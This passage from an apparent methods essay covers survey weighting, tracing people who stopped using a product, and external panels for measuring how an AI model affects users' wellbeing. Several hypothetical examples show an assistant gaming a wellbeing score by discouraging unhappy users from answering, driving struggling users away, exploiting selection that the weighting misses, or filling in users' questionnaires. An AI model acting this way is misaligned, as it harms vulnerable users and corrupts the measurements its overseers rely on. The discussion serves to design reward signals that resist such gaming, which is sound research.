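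The evidence on adding telephone calls is better. The Canadian Social Survey gives people two weeks to answer online, then four more weeks in which it also telephones those who haven't answered. In two rounds, it telephoned only a random part of the nonresponders: 75% in autumn 2022 and 50% in early 2024. The others continued to get letters, emails and text messages. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, simulated this design with response probabilities chosen to resemble the survey's own data. In the simulation, an average of 25% of people answered in the first two weeks. Another 31% answered later if they could get phone calls, compared with 15% if they got only written reminders.

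This design raises a problem that Hansen and Hurwitz's estimator does not cover, because it assumes that contact stops for everyone outside the subsample. In Canada, some people outside it still answered late. Ignoring their answers wastes data, but giving the telephoned people their full weight as well would count some kinds of people twice. Mather and colleagues therefore keep the late answers from people who were not telephoned and reduce the weight of late answers from people who were. If φ is the chance of being telephoned and q is a person's chance of answering late without calls divided by their chance with calls, the weight is

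1/φ − q × (1 − φ)/φ.

With φ = 0.5 and q = 15/31, the weight is 1.52 instead of 2. A developer could use the same formula if it kept emailing reminders to all its nonresponders and telephoned one in ten of them. With the same q, each late answer from a telephoned person would count 5.6 times instead of 10.

In the simulation, when the outcome was related to traits missing from the survey's address list, estimates that did not correct for the subsampling became more biased as the share of people telephoned fell. With the new weights, telephoning fewer people did not substantially increase the bias. But no method removed the bias in an outcome linked to how busy people were, which the survey never recorded.

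A change of mode can also alter what people say, since some may not want to admit to a stranger on the telephone that their life is going badly. If this raised the ratings of everyone pursued by 0.3 points, the estimate for all users would rise by 0.2, because the pursued people represent 66% of them. NORC's *What's New in 2024*, a guide to the General Social Survey, warns that apparent changes in opinion since 2021 may come from new methods, including the addition of a web questionnaire. In 2022 and 2024, NORC randomly chose whether to offer each person the web questionnaire or an interview first. A developer could pursue people by phone but send them a link to the original questionnaire, so that everyone answers in the same mode.

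### Predicting who will answer

A cheaper remedy is to estimate each person's probability of answering and weight each answer by the inverse of that probability. These weights work like those for unequal invitation probabilities, except that the developer has to estimate the probabilities.

TikTok adjusts for users who do not answer its surveys by weighting the answers it receives. *USM* (Unbiased Survey Modeling; Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes surveys that appear between videos and ask whether users liked a recent video or found it inappropriate. One model learns to predict the answers, and TikTok uses its predictions to help rank videos. A separate model predicts whether a user who sees a survey will submit it, based on the user's demographics, how many surveys they have submitted before, and data about the video. TikTok then weights each answer by one divided by the predicted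 chance of submission.

The weights made the predictions more accurate. For the satisfaction survey, the chance that the model would score a randomly chosen disliked video above one that was not disliked rose from 74% to 77%. In live tests, the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate fell by 3.5%. The benefits were largest among users who were unlikely to submit a survey. But the researchers could check predictions only against submitted answers, so even the results for these users come from those who answered. The whole system, which included other improvements, also reduced reports and dislikes by 1% to 2.3%. This evidence is broader because any user can report or dislike a video, although many never do.

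This kind of weighting works if people with the same records are equally likely to answer, however they feel, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". *Double Sampling for Informatively Missing Data in Electronic Health Record‐Based Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) explains how it can fail in a study of weight-loss surgery. Patients who do badly may see their doctors more often, which makes their records more complete, or they may leave for another provider and disappear from the records. The size and direction of the bias are unclear, and researchers can't test the assumption from the records alone because they contain no outcomes for the missing patients.

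In the running example, suppose the developer's records show whose use of the assistant dropped last month. Use dropped for 50% of people doing badly and 10% of people doing well, so the signal is fairly informative. Of the 1,800 invited people whose use dropped, 420 answer, with a mean of 5.81. Of the other 8,200, 2,980 answer, with a mean of 6.83. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the people invited gives 0.18 × 5.81 + 0.82 × 6.83 = 6.65. The correction removes only 0.06 of the 0.71-point bias, because within each group, people doing badly are still a quarter as likely to answer as people doing well.

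Two-phase sampling replaces "missing at random" with a weaker assumption. Levis and colleagues require that every nonresponder has some chance of being pursued and reached, and that among nonresponders with the same records, being reached is unrelated to the outcome. If everyone who is pursued answers, the random draw guarantees that this assumption holds. If some don't, the developer again relies on an assumption, but about fewer people.

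Even an incomplete pursuit can show that a model is wrong. The weighting model above implies a mean of 6.62 for the nonresponders, but the 408 who answer when pursued have a mean of 6.12. The difference is about four times its standard error, so the developer would know the model is wrong, even though the mean from the pursuit overstates how well the nonresponders are doing.

### Why training makes weighting less reliable

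Training an assistant on a weighted score changes which behaviour is rewarded. Suppose the assistant becomes less pleasant to everyone whose use has dropped, and half as many of them answer the survey. The unweighted mean rises from 6.71 to 6.76, but the weighted mean stays at 6.65 because the remaining answers from that group are given more weight. Now suppose the assistant instead halves the response rate among people doing badly, whether or not their use has dropped. The weighted mean rises to 6.81. Weighting removes the reward only for selection that the records capture, so training would tend to favour selection that they miss.

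An assistant is well placed to find such gaps because it reads what people tell it, while the weighting model may have only account data. Similarly, Williams and colleagues' model shifted to the kind of manipulation that their filter missed.

The next table shows what happens if nobody doing badly answers the original invitation any more, but pursuit works as well as before.

| How the developer calculates the score | Before | After |
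|---|---|---|
| Mean of the people who answer the invitation | 6.71 | 7.00 |
| The same answers, weighted by recorded use | 6.65 | 7.00 |
| Pursuit that reaches 70% of those doing well and 40% of those doing badly | 6.32 | 6.35 |
| Pursuit that reaches everyone | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Even the incomplete pursuit removes about 90% of what the assistant could gain by silencing unhappy users. But people annoyed with the assistant may also refuse to talk to anyone calling on the developer's behalf. If the share of unhappy people who answer when pursued also fell from 40% to 20%, the score would reach 6.64. Having an outside survey firm make the calls could reduce this risk.

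### The case for modelling

People who prefer modelling can reply that pursuit is slow, costly and never complete. The American Community Survey reaches its nonresponders only in the third month, and by then a developer may have replaced the AI model being evaluated. People who answer ten weeks late may also struggle to say how they felt on the original date. Pursuing 660 people at $20 each costs $13,200, and comparing two versions of an assistant doubles that. With a standard error of 0.07 for each version, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 points or more. The developer would still need a statistical model to account for the people who never answered. A platform that ranks videos every second also can't wait for phone calls, while a statistical model can correct every answer as it arrives.

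The modellers could also improve their predictions by using people's conversations, which would reveal much more about who was unhappy than usage frequency alone. The weights would then account for more of the information available to the assistant, but people would lose some privacy. This would not help with people who conceal their distress.

These objections are strongest where a developer needs a quick, frequent signal. They are weaker for decisions such as whether to release a new version, which can wait some weeks and affect every user if they are wrong. The developer can also combine weighting with pursuit. In the running example, it could weight answers as they arrive and subtract half a point from its predictions for nonresponders, since the last pursuit showed those predictions were half a point too high. The corrected score would be 6.32, the same as the pursuit gave. But if the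 assistant then silenced everyone doing badly, the corrected score would rise to 6.66, while a new pursuit would give 6.35. Because a round of training can make an earlier correction out of date, the developer would need to repeat the pursuit before using the score to choose a version.

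## Finding people who have stopped using the product

Pursuing nonresponders recovers people who ignore an invitation, but it can't recover people who left before the developer drew up the list. Suppose half of the people doing badly in the running example give up on the assistant between March and September, while nobody's wellbeing changes. The 900,000 people who still use it in September average

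(800,000 × 7 + 100,000 × 2) / 900,000 = 6.44.

If the developer invited 10,000 current users at random and all of them answered, the margin of error would be only ±0.04. But the score would have risen by 0.44 points since March even though nobody was better off. The million people who used the assistant in March, including those who have since stopped, still average 6.0.

People also leave because an assistant has solved their problem, and a survey of current users can't tell the difference.

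| What happens to 100,000 of the people doing badly | Mean of current users in September | Mean of everyone who used the assistant in March |
|---|---|---|
| They leave, and their wellbeing stays at 2 | 6.44 | 6.0 |
| They leave, and their wellbeing falls to 1 | 6.44 | 5.9 |
| The assistant helps them reach 7, and they leave | 6.44 | 6.5 |
| The assistant helps them reach 7, and they stay | 6.50 | 6.5 |

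Training on the current users' score would give the assistant the same reward for driving away 100,000 struggling people as for helping them so well that they no longer need it. The reward would be slightly higher if the people it helped kept using it.

### Keeping leavers in the cohort

Researchers can include people who have stopped using an AI assistant by choosing a group of users, called a cohort, at the start of the study and following all of them to the end. For example, a developer could draw 10,000 users at random on 1 March and ask all of them how they are on 1 September, including those who have stopped using the assistant. Medical trials use a similar rule, called intention to treat, which counts patients in a drug's results even if they stop taking it.

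The developer should decide in advance what counts as having stopped, such as 90 days without use. This definition affects only how the developer tries to reach people, and the score includes everyone in the cohort either way.

Some contented people will leave too. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 cohort members doing badly stop using the assistant, along with 800 of the 8,000 doing well. The 8,200 who remain average 6.39, and for simplicity all of them answer. Instead of searching for all 1,800 leavers, the developer draws 300 at random and tries to trace them by email, post and telephone. If it gets answers from 70% of those doing well and 40% of those doing badly, it hears from about 160 people with a mean of 4.92. Combining the two groups as in two-phase sampling gives

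0.82 × 6.39 + 0.18 × 4.92 = 6.13.

This removes about two-thirds of the error, even though tracing found fewer of the unhappy leavers. The small number of answers matters little because leavers make up only 18% of the cohort, so the standard error of 0.23 in their mean adds 0.04 to the uncertainty of the overall score.

A cohort drawn in March doesn't include people who join in April, so the developer needs to start new cohorts regularly. It should draw some of them from people who have just signed up, because a list of established users leaves out everyone who tried the assistant for a week and gave up.

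### Tracing patients who left HIV clinics

The best-tested use of tracing is in HIV programmes in Africa. Patients need antiretroviral drugs for life, but many stop coming to the clinic, and often there is no death register to show whether they have died. The usual survival estimate counts these patients only until their last visit. This works only if they die at the same rate as patients who keep their appointments.

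Patients who dropped out of care at two clinics in western Kenya died much more often than those who stayed. Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues (2008), in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts*, studied 8,977 adults who had enrolled at the clinics over about two years. At enrollment, outreach workers filled in a card with each patient's contact details and a map to their home. The researchers classed 3,624 patients as dropouts because they had missed visits. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of them and found 621.

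Based on the clinics' routine records, estimated mortality one year after enrolment was 1.7%. Adding the deaths that outreach workers discovered raised the estimate to 2.8%. This was still far too low, because each located patient represented only themselves. When the researchers weighted the 621 located patients to represent all 3,624 dropouts, so that each counted almost six times, the estimate rose to 9.2% or 9.9%, depending on the method.

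Losing a smaller share of patients can still cause a large error. Henriques, Pujades-Rodriguez and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Methods to Correct Survival Estimates and Survival Regression Analysis*, studied 6,727 people starting treatment in a rural district of Malawi. Only 583, about 9%, were lost within a year. Survey workers searched for the 305 who had an address in the district, trying at least three times for each. They found out whether 202 of them were alive or dead. About 60% of those 202 had died, compared with 10% of the patients who were not lost. Correcting for the lost patients lowered estimated one-year survival from 91% to 85% among women and from 84% to 77% among men. Updating only the traced patients' records lowered it by about 2 percentage points.

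Henriques and colleagues also calculated a worst case, in which every lost patient died right after their last visit. Survival would then have been 82% among women and 72% among men. These limits are close enough to the corrected figures to be useful because so few patients were lost. The limits would be much wider for a wellbeing survey that lost half its cohort.

The missing patients also distorted comparisons between groups. In the uncorrected data, patients who had tuberculosis when they started treatment died at almost the same rate as the others (a ratio of 1.07), but after correction their death rate was more than twice as high. Patients with tuberculosis were more likely to be lost, so the clinic's records missed more of their deaths. An AI developer could make the same mistake with people who use an assistant for emotional support. If those who get worse tend to leave, the ones who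 remain may seem to be doing as well as other users.

### Choosing whom to trace

Traced patients can represent untraced patients only if the tracers' choice doesn't depend on how patients are doing. In Kenya, outreach workers gave priority to people who had been on treatment for less than three months. In the Malawian data, death rates fell with each month of treatment, so these patients were probably at higher risk than the average dropout. Kenya's corrected mortality may therefore be too high, although the true figure is very unlikely to have been close to 1.7%.

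*The effect of tracer contact on return to care* (Beres, Mody and colleagues, 2021) describes the study with the strongest design, which took place in Zambia. The researchers listed 24,164 lost patients from 71 health facilities. They drew 31 facilities at random, giving larger ones a higher chance, and then drew patients at random within each, for a sample of 4,380. Tracers looked for these patients in random order, so if time ran out, those not yet sought would be a random subset of the sample. They checked each patient's paper file, then telephoned or visited, making at least three attempts in person over several months.

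| What tracing found in Zambia | Share of the 4,380 patients |
|---|---|
| In care at the original clinic | 23% |
| In care at another clinic | 14% |
| Alive and out of care | 13% |
| Alive, but the study could not tell whether they were in care | 8% |
| Dead | 13% |
| Tracing failed | 30% |

More than a third of the patients listed as lost in the electronic records were still in treatment, so treating all of them as failures would have been as wrong as ignoring them.

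Tracing without a random draw can miss a whole group of people, as may have happened at a clinic in Kampala, Uganda. Kiragga, Castelnuovo and colleagues (2013) studied 5,633 of its patients, of whom 806 were lost to follow-up (*Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up*). The clinic tried to trace the 406 for whom it had contact details and found out what had happened to 176. Of these, 107 had died and 69 had moved to another clinic. The Kampala clinic reported nobody who was alive and out of care, a group that made up 13% of the Zambian sample. Such people may well have been among the 230 it looked for and couldn't find, or the 400 it never looked for.

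The researchers could check their correction against a separate group of 559 patients from the same clinic. Staff phoned anyone in that group who missed a visit and went to their home if nobody answered, so they lost track of only 20 people.

| Time since starting treatment | Deaths, routine records | Deaths, corrected by tracing | Deaths, closely followed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
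| 2 years | 6.6% | 15.8% | 17.5% |
| 3 years | 7.4% | 18.5% | 19.0% |

Tracing closed most of the gap, and almost all of it by the third year. But the correction was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.8% to 21.2% in the first year. The closely followed patients had also started treatment with more advanced disease, so part of the first-year gap may be real. The comparison suggests that tracing greatly improves on routine records, but it can't show how much bias the missing contact details caused.

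The closely followed group suggests that a developer could also follow a small cohort closely enough that it rarely loses anyone, instead of tracing a sample of the people who leave a large cohort.

Delay probably makes tracing harder. The Ugandan patients the clinic found had typically been missing for 278 days, compared with 496 days for those it looked for but did not find. A developer can make tracing easier by asking cohort members to confirm their contact details every couple of months. It should still ask everyone about their wellbeing on the same fixed dates.

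### When tracing changes the outcome

The Zambian tracers also encouraged patients who were out of care to return, and sometimes accompanied them to the clinic. That may have been right for people with a deadly disease, but the traced patients' later outcomes might then no longer have represented those of untraced patients.

Random selection allowed Beres and colleagues to measure the effect of tracing. Within two years, 26.7% of the patients drawn for tracing had returned to care, compared with 25.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that contact with a tracer raised the chance of returning by 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2 to 8. They found no clear effect overall, perhaps because tracers reached the typical patient almost 15 months after they were lost to follow-up. Among patients confirmed to be out of care, the rate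 of return was about two and a half times as high in the week after contact as two weeks to a month after it, which suggests that tracing led some people to return sooner.

A developer has a commercial reason to win back its leavers, so it may be tempted to put a discount in the tracing email. In the earlier example, each of the 300 leavers drawn for tracing represents six leavers. If the email brought 60 of them back and improved their wellbeing, they would count as 360 people helped by the assistant in the next wave. The email should ask for an answer without mentioning new features or inviting anyone to return. The developer can then compare how many traced and untraced leavers return to the product, as the Zambian study did.

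### What Anthropic's two-wave study can show

Anthropic's two-wave study, published on 2 December 2026, found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The participants were paid volunteers and leaned towards heavy users and paying customers, according to Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026). Diario TI reports that only 624 of the 2,192 people who took part in March (28%) answered again in September, and that those who had cut down their use dropped out more often.

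Among the 624, average life satisfaction, relationships and self-knowledge did not change significantly. A News reports that their confidence in their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. These averages compare the same people in March and September, so losing participants who were already unhappy in March could not by itself make the September averages look better. The comparison is therefore more informative than two separate surveys of current users. It is reasonable evidence that people who stayed in the study did not, on average, become much less satisfied with their lives over the six months.

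The averages don't show what happened to the other 1,568 people. If their confidence fell by 0.27 points, as it did among respondents aged 18 to 24, the average fall for the whole March group would be 0.22 points instead of 0.09.

A stable average can also hide a decline if people whose lives get worse are less likely to answer. For example, suppose half of a cohort gains a point and the other half loses one, so the true average doesn't change. If 40% of those who gained and 20% of those who lost answer the second survey, the respondents' average rises by 0.33 points. The overall response rate here is 30%, about the same as in Anthropic's study.

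Anthropic can partly check for this by comparing the two groups' scores from March, much as Clark and colleagues did with the session scores of Doncaster's patients. Similar scores would be reassuring, but they wouldn't show what happened after March. To find that out, the company would need to trace a random sample of the missing participants.

The study also started with people who were using Claude in March, so it missed anyone who had already left. This makes it hard to interpret the finding, reported by A News, that how long people had used Claude had almost no relationship with their wellbeing. Suppose half of the people doing badly leave in their first year, as in the running example, and everyone who stays becomes 0.44 points less happy. Long-standing users would then average 6.0, the same as newcomers, and the survey would find no relationship even though using the assistant had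 made people worse off. The heaviest 1% of users showed no sign of lower wellbeing, according to HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες*, but the study also missed any heavy users who felt worse and quit before March.

Following people after they stop using Claude would not settle what caused the decline among young adults. Changes in their use of Claude did not explain it, and HuffPost Greece points out that many of them start a course or a job in September. Anthropic is preparing a study that includes young people who don't use Claude, which should help separate the effects of the product from those of the time of year.

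### What carries over from clinics to software

A developer can use the same basic method as the HIV studies, listing the cohort, drawing leavers at random, trying several times to reach them, and weighting their answers. But the HIV studies mostly needed to know whether someone was alive or in care, which tracers can learn from a relative or a file. Paper files were enough to establish the status of about 1,350 of the 4,380 Zambian patients before anyone made a telephone call. Tracers spoke to only 1,158 patients, or 26%, while they were still out of care and within two years of their loss to follow-up. Only the person concerned can rate their own wellbeing, so a developer should expect a success rate closer to 26% than to the 70% for whom the Zambian study established some outcome.

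Developers usually also know less about where to find people. Many accounts have little more than an email address, which the owner may rarely check, and a home visit from an AI company would alarm most people. An equivalent of the Kenyan locator card could partly solve this. When people join the cohort, the developer can ask for a second email address or a telephone number, and for permission to use it if they stop using the product. The law limits how long the developer may keep these details. People who refuse remain in the cohort, and the developer should count them as missing if it can't reach them later.

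Someone who abandons a personal account may still use the assistant every day through an employer's, just as some of the Zambian patients were in care elsewhere. The developer would list that person as a leaver, and their answers could make leavers look better or worse than they really are. The developer can therefore ask leavers whether they have stopped using the assistant altogether. People with two accounts also have about twice the usual chance of being drawn. To correct for this, the developer can ask everyone how many accounts they had when it drew the cohort, then halve the weight of those who had two.

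People who delete their accounts are harder to reach, because their contact details may be deleted too. They may be especially angry or worried about privacy, so other people who leave can't safely represent them. If 300 of the 10,000 cohort members delete their accounts and become unreachable, the worst-case bounds widen by 3% of the scale, or 0.3 points. The developer should publish the number of deletions for each cohort, because a rise could be the only sign that a new version of the assistant is driving people away.

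HIV patients who stop treatment without moving to another clinic are almost always worse off, so clinics have good reason to treat retention as a goal. But leaving an assistant can be a good sign, because the person may have found a job, finished a thesis or started talking to a friend again. England's therapy services counted patients who had no final score as not having improved. Doing the same with people who stop using an assistant would penalize it for solving problems quickly and encourage it to keep people coming back.

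Developers should therefore ask the people they trace about their wellbeing first and then ask why they left, so that the second question doesn't affect the rating. Possible answers include no longer needing help, switching to another product, cost, privacy, bad advice and feeling that they used the assistant too much. These answers can help explain a change in the score, but developers shouldn't use them to decide whose ratings to include, because a team that could exclude everyone who left for "unrelated reasons" would have an incentive to classify unhappy leavers that way.

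Stopping can itself change how people feel. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely than the others, and the difference persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also spent more time socializing and saw more people in person. The researchers asked these participants to stop, so people who leave by choice may respond differently. But the experiment shows that leavers' ratings in September can reflect both their time with the assistant and their life without it.

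A cohort's average can't show on its own whether an assistant is good for people, because other events affect it too. Someone who loses their job may cancel a subscription and become unhappy, even if the assistant had nothing to do with either. To test a new version, the developer can run an A/B test within the cohort and compare everyone assigned to each version, including those who stopped using it. Job losses should then be about equally common in both groups. If the new version drives unhappy people away without changing their lives, the two groups' true averages will be the same.

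## Using panels recruited outside the product

With an external panel, a survey organisation recruits members of the general public, asks which of them use the assistant, and questions them about their wellbeing through its own letters, emails and calls. A developer that surveys former users itself can trace only those who once appeared in its records, and it has to persuade them to reply to a company they may have left in annoyance.

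Suppose the million users in the running example live in a country of 10 million adults. A random panel of 24,500 adults would include about 2,450 users, and about 490 of those would be doing badly. Giving up the assistant would not remove any of them from the panel.

### From a postal address to a panel member

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, surveys a group called the American Trends Panel. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) describes how people join it. Pew draws households at random from a US Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and posts each one a letter and an advance incentive. It asks for the adult with the next birthday, so that the person keenest on surveys can't simply volunteer. Members answer online or by telephone and earn $5 to $20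 per survey, depending on how hard it is to reach people like them.

In June 2026, Pew invited 4,069 panel members to a survey about chatbots and health, and 3,488 (86%) answered. Far more people had dropped out before that stage.

| Stage | Share who get through | Left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the recruitment survey | 12% | 120 |
| Agree to join the panel | 74% | 89 |
| Still active in June 2026 | 40% | 36 |
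| Answer the June survey | 86% | 31 |

The overall response rate is therefore 3%, compared with 34% for the in-product survey in the running example, but a low rate does not by itself cause bias. If 3.2% of people doing well and 2.5% of people doing badly completed all four stages, the panel's mean would be 6.18, much closer to the true 6.0 than the in-product survey's 6.71. But nobody knows the real percentages, and at such low rates even a gap of less than one percentage point matters. Pew weights its answers to match the population on many characteristics, including age, education, religion, party and internet use. It also weights on volunteering, because people who volunteer for charities are probably more willing to take surveys.

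People sign up for opt-in panels themselves instead of being drawn at random, and the company then chooses members whose mix of characteristics resembles the population's. Anthropic (2026) used the polling company YouGov's online panel for its Anthropic Public Record, the first of its surveys to reach people who don't use AI. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. It set quotas for age, gender, education and race within each state, and the results are weighted to match the population.

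Anthropic's margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points covers only sampling error. In another survey matched to the population, Chooi found a correlation of −0.003 between whether people answered and what they thought. With the same correlation here, 51,993 answers from roughly 275 million people would be about as accurate as 20 random ones. Other questions may be much less prone to selection, but the survey can't show which.

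Recruiting by post limits how people can join a panel, because nobody can join Pew's unless a letter reaches their home. But when 97% of people drop out along the way, a panel that begins with a random draw still depends heavily on who is willing to take part. A developer that pays for its own panel could improve it by following up with a random subsample of the households that ignored the letter.

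### What the assistant can still influence

With an external panel, the postal list determines who can be asked, and the survey organisation decides whom to invite and when. The organisation also keeps its members' contact details whether or not they use the assistant. This protects four of the five steps from user to data point. The remaining step, answering, is only partly protected, because an unhappy user has less reason to refuse an unrelated organisation than to refuse the developer, but may still feel too low to fill in a questionnaire.

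Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, show that an outside panel can reach people who have stopped using a product. They used Prolific, an online platform for recruiting paid study participants, to survey 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered again, including 108 who had stopped using Character.AI and whom a survey inside the app would probably have missed.

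Most of the people who didn't return had left Prolific. About 704 of the original participants were no longer active there, and of the remaining 478 or so, 92% answered. People with lower wellbeing in the first survey were more likely to return, and heavy chatbot users were less likely to. The researchers used a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the later results for it, but they acknowledge that it can't remove bias from factors they didn't observe. The loss of heavy users is a concern for a wellbeing programme because an assistant can influence how much people use it.

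Panel members who use the assistant are still exposed to it, and their answers, like those in any survey, can't show whether their lives have improved or they only describe them more cheerfully. The assistant could also affect who counts as a user, because a score that covered only current users would rise if unhappy ones left. The survey organisation should therefore ask about use in March and include everyone who said yes when it calculates the score in September.

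Neither the assistant nor the developer could easily give panel members special treatment, because neither has the list. The assistant could still recognise a few members who mention the panel or ask for help with a questionnaire.

### Opinions about chatbots and the wellbeing of their users

Panel surveys about AI often ask for people's opinions, which can differ greatly from their own experiences. Kikuchi and colleagues asked whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with certain problems. For loneliness, 39% said hurt and 19% said help; for depression, 36% and 17%; and for stress, 29% and 22%. About three in ten were unsure about each problem. These are mostly judgements about other people, since only one in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*.

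When people describe the effect on themselves, the balance reverses. In a survey of 496 American adults reported in Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 10% said that talking to chatbots had made their loneliness better and 5% said worse, while 45% reported no change and 40% had never talked to one. Both surveys could be right, because most chatbot users may not be lonely. But neither measured anyone's wellbeing. To say whether a chatbot has made them less lonely, people have to guess how lonely they would have been without it.

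The Anthropic Public Record, which asked about hopes, fears and trust, found a similar mismatch. Fifty-six percent of respondents worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of the worried respondents said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Training an assistant to improve such opinions would reward it for its reputation, regardless of what it did for its users.

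A wellbeing panel should ask people to rate their own lives, preferably before any question mentions AI, and record their use of the assistant separately. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a suitable measure in a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users on Prolific. Participants rated six statements from an established questionnaire, covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

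That survey recruited only users, whereas a general panel also includes people who don't use the assistant. If the ratings of both groups fall by the same amount, the assistant is probably not the cause. This comparison is also limited because users and nonusers differ in other ways. Kikuchi and colleagues found, for example, that adults under 50, college graduates and people with high incomes were more likely to use chatbots for health information.

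### How small a difference a panel can detect

Suppose the developer compares the panel's users with people who answered inside the product. The number of people needed in each sample is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²,

where d is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 2.5, this simplifies to 98 / d².

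| Difference | Users in each sample | Adults to screen if 10% are users | Adults to screen if 4% are users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | about 200 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | about 390 | 3,900 | 9,800 |
| 0.2 | 2,450 | 24,500 | 61,250 |
| 0.1 | 9,800 | 98,000 | 245,000 |

The first row shows that a small panel could detect the 0.71-point bias in the running example's in-product survey. Detecting a gap of 0.2 points would require a sample about 12 times as large, because the gap is smaller by a factor of about 3.5 and the required sample grows with the square of that factor.

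The percentages in the table resemble real ones. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on a February survey of 5,119 adults. The Next Web reports that 10% of them used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. The survey therefore reached about 510 people who use chatbots for emotional support. Two surveys that each reached that many could detect a difference of 0.44 points between them.

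Weighting reduces precision, so more people must be screened. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of ±1.6 percentage points for the February survey, the same as for about 3,750 equally weighted random answers. With the same loss of precision, detecting a gap of 0.2 would require screening about 33,400 adults instead of 24,500. A survey as large as Anthropic's would be just large enough if a tenth of its respondents used the product, leaving aside any bias from the opt-in panel.

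Using in-product ratings, which are cheap, reduces the cost of a panel. If the developer has tens of thousands of them, the panel needs only about half as many users, who can be found by screening 12,250 adults. The survey organisation can also ask about use in a yearly profile survey, then invite known users directly. When the aim is to measure change, questioning the same people twice reduces the cost even more. If people's first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.6, detecting an average change of 0.2 takes 980 users, or 9,800 screened adults.

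### Mistaken users and practised respondents

All these numbers depend on people reporting their use correctly. According to The Next Web, many people in Pew's survey used smartwatches or smart speakers with AI features without identifying them as AI tools. Suppose 90% of an assistant's users say that they use it, and 5% of nonusers say so by mistake. Out of 24,500 adults, about 2,200 users and 1,100 nonusers would say yes, so a third of the people counted as users would be nonusers. If the assistant raised its users' wellbeing by 0.2 points, the measured gain would be only 0.13, and detecting it would take more than twice as many people.

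People's answers about how they use a chatbot also depend on the question. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, 11.8% of participants chose companionship when asked for their one main reason for using Character.AI, but 51.0% described their relationship with the chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner." A panel that followed only the first group would miss most of the people who might depend on a chatbot emotionally.

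Answering surveys can change people, a problem known as panel conditioning. Someone who rates their loneliness every month may start to notice it more, or do something about it. Someone who learns that saying yes to a question about chatbots leads to ten more questions may say no next time. To check for this, the organisation can recruit new members regularly, as Pew does about once a year, and compare their first answers with those of long-standing members. With 1,000 users in each group, the comparison could detect a difference of about 0.3 points. The comparison would also reflect differences between people who stay on panels and people who leave, so a gap wouldn't prove that the questions had changed anyone.

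### Answers written by AI

Paid online surveys attract fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people exchange tips on getting into surveys. Some also trade worker IDs for MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could fill in surveys with coherent answers and pass his attention checks and AI-detection tests. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human, according to the abstract reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

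In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood conflates three problems: people who get a chatbot to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a panel without human help. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent inside a panel would also need a credible account history and would have to pass checks on devices and behaviour across many surveys. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is still useful.

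Estimates of how often AI answers surveys vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detector.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, then kept the five that caught many agents but very few people. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed at least one of the five. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly higher than the in-person rate, to 41% on MTurk. Verasight, which recruits partly by address,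 had a rate of 8.6%. Each platform supplied only 76 to 205 respondents, and people who paste in text may also fail the tests. Both studies suggest that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

A change in the share of AI-written answers can look like a change in wellbeing. Suppose the people on a panel give an average rating of 6.0, and 10% of the answers come from AI agents whose ratings average 7.5. The panel's mean is then 6.15. If the agents' share rises to 20% by the next wave, the mean rises by 0.15 to 6.30, even though people's ratings still average 6.0.

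The agents that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tested included ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that can carry out tasks for its user. If panel members in a survey about AI users let the assistant under study fill in their questionnaires, its policy shapes the answers directly, and training on those answers could reward the assistant for reporting that its users are happy.

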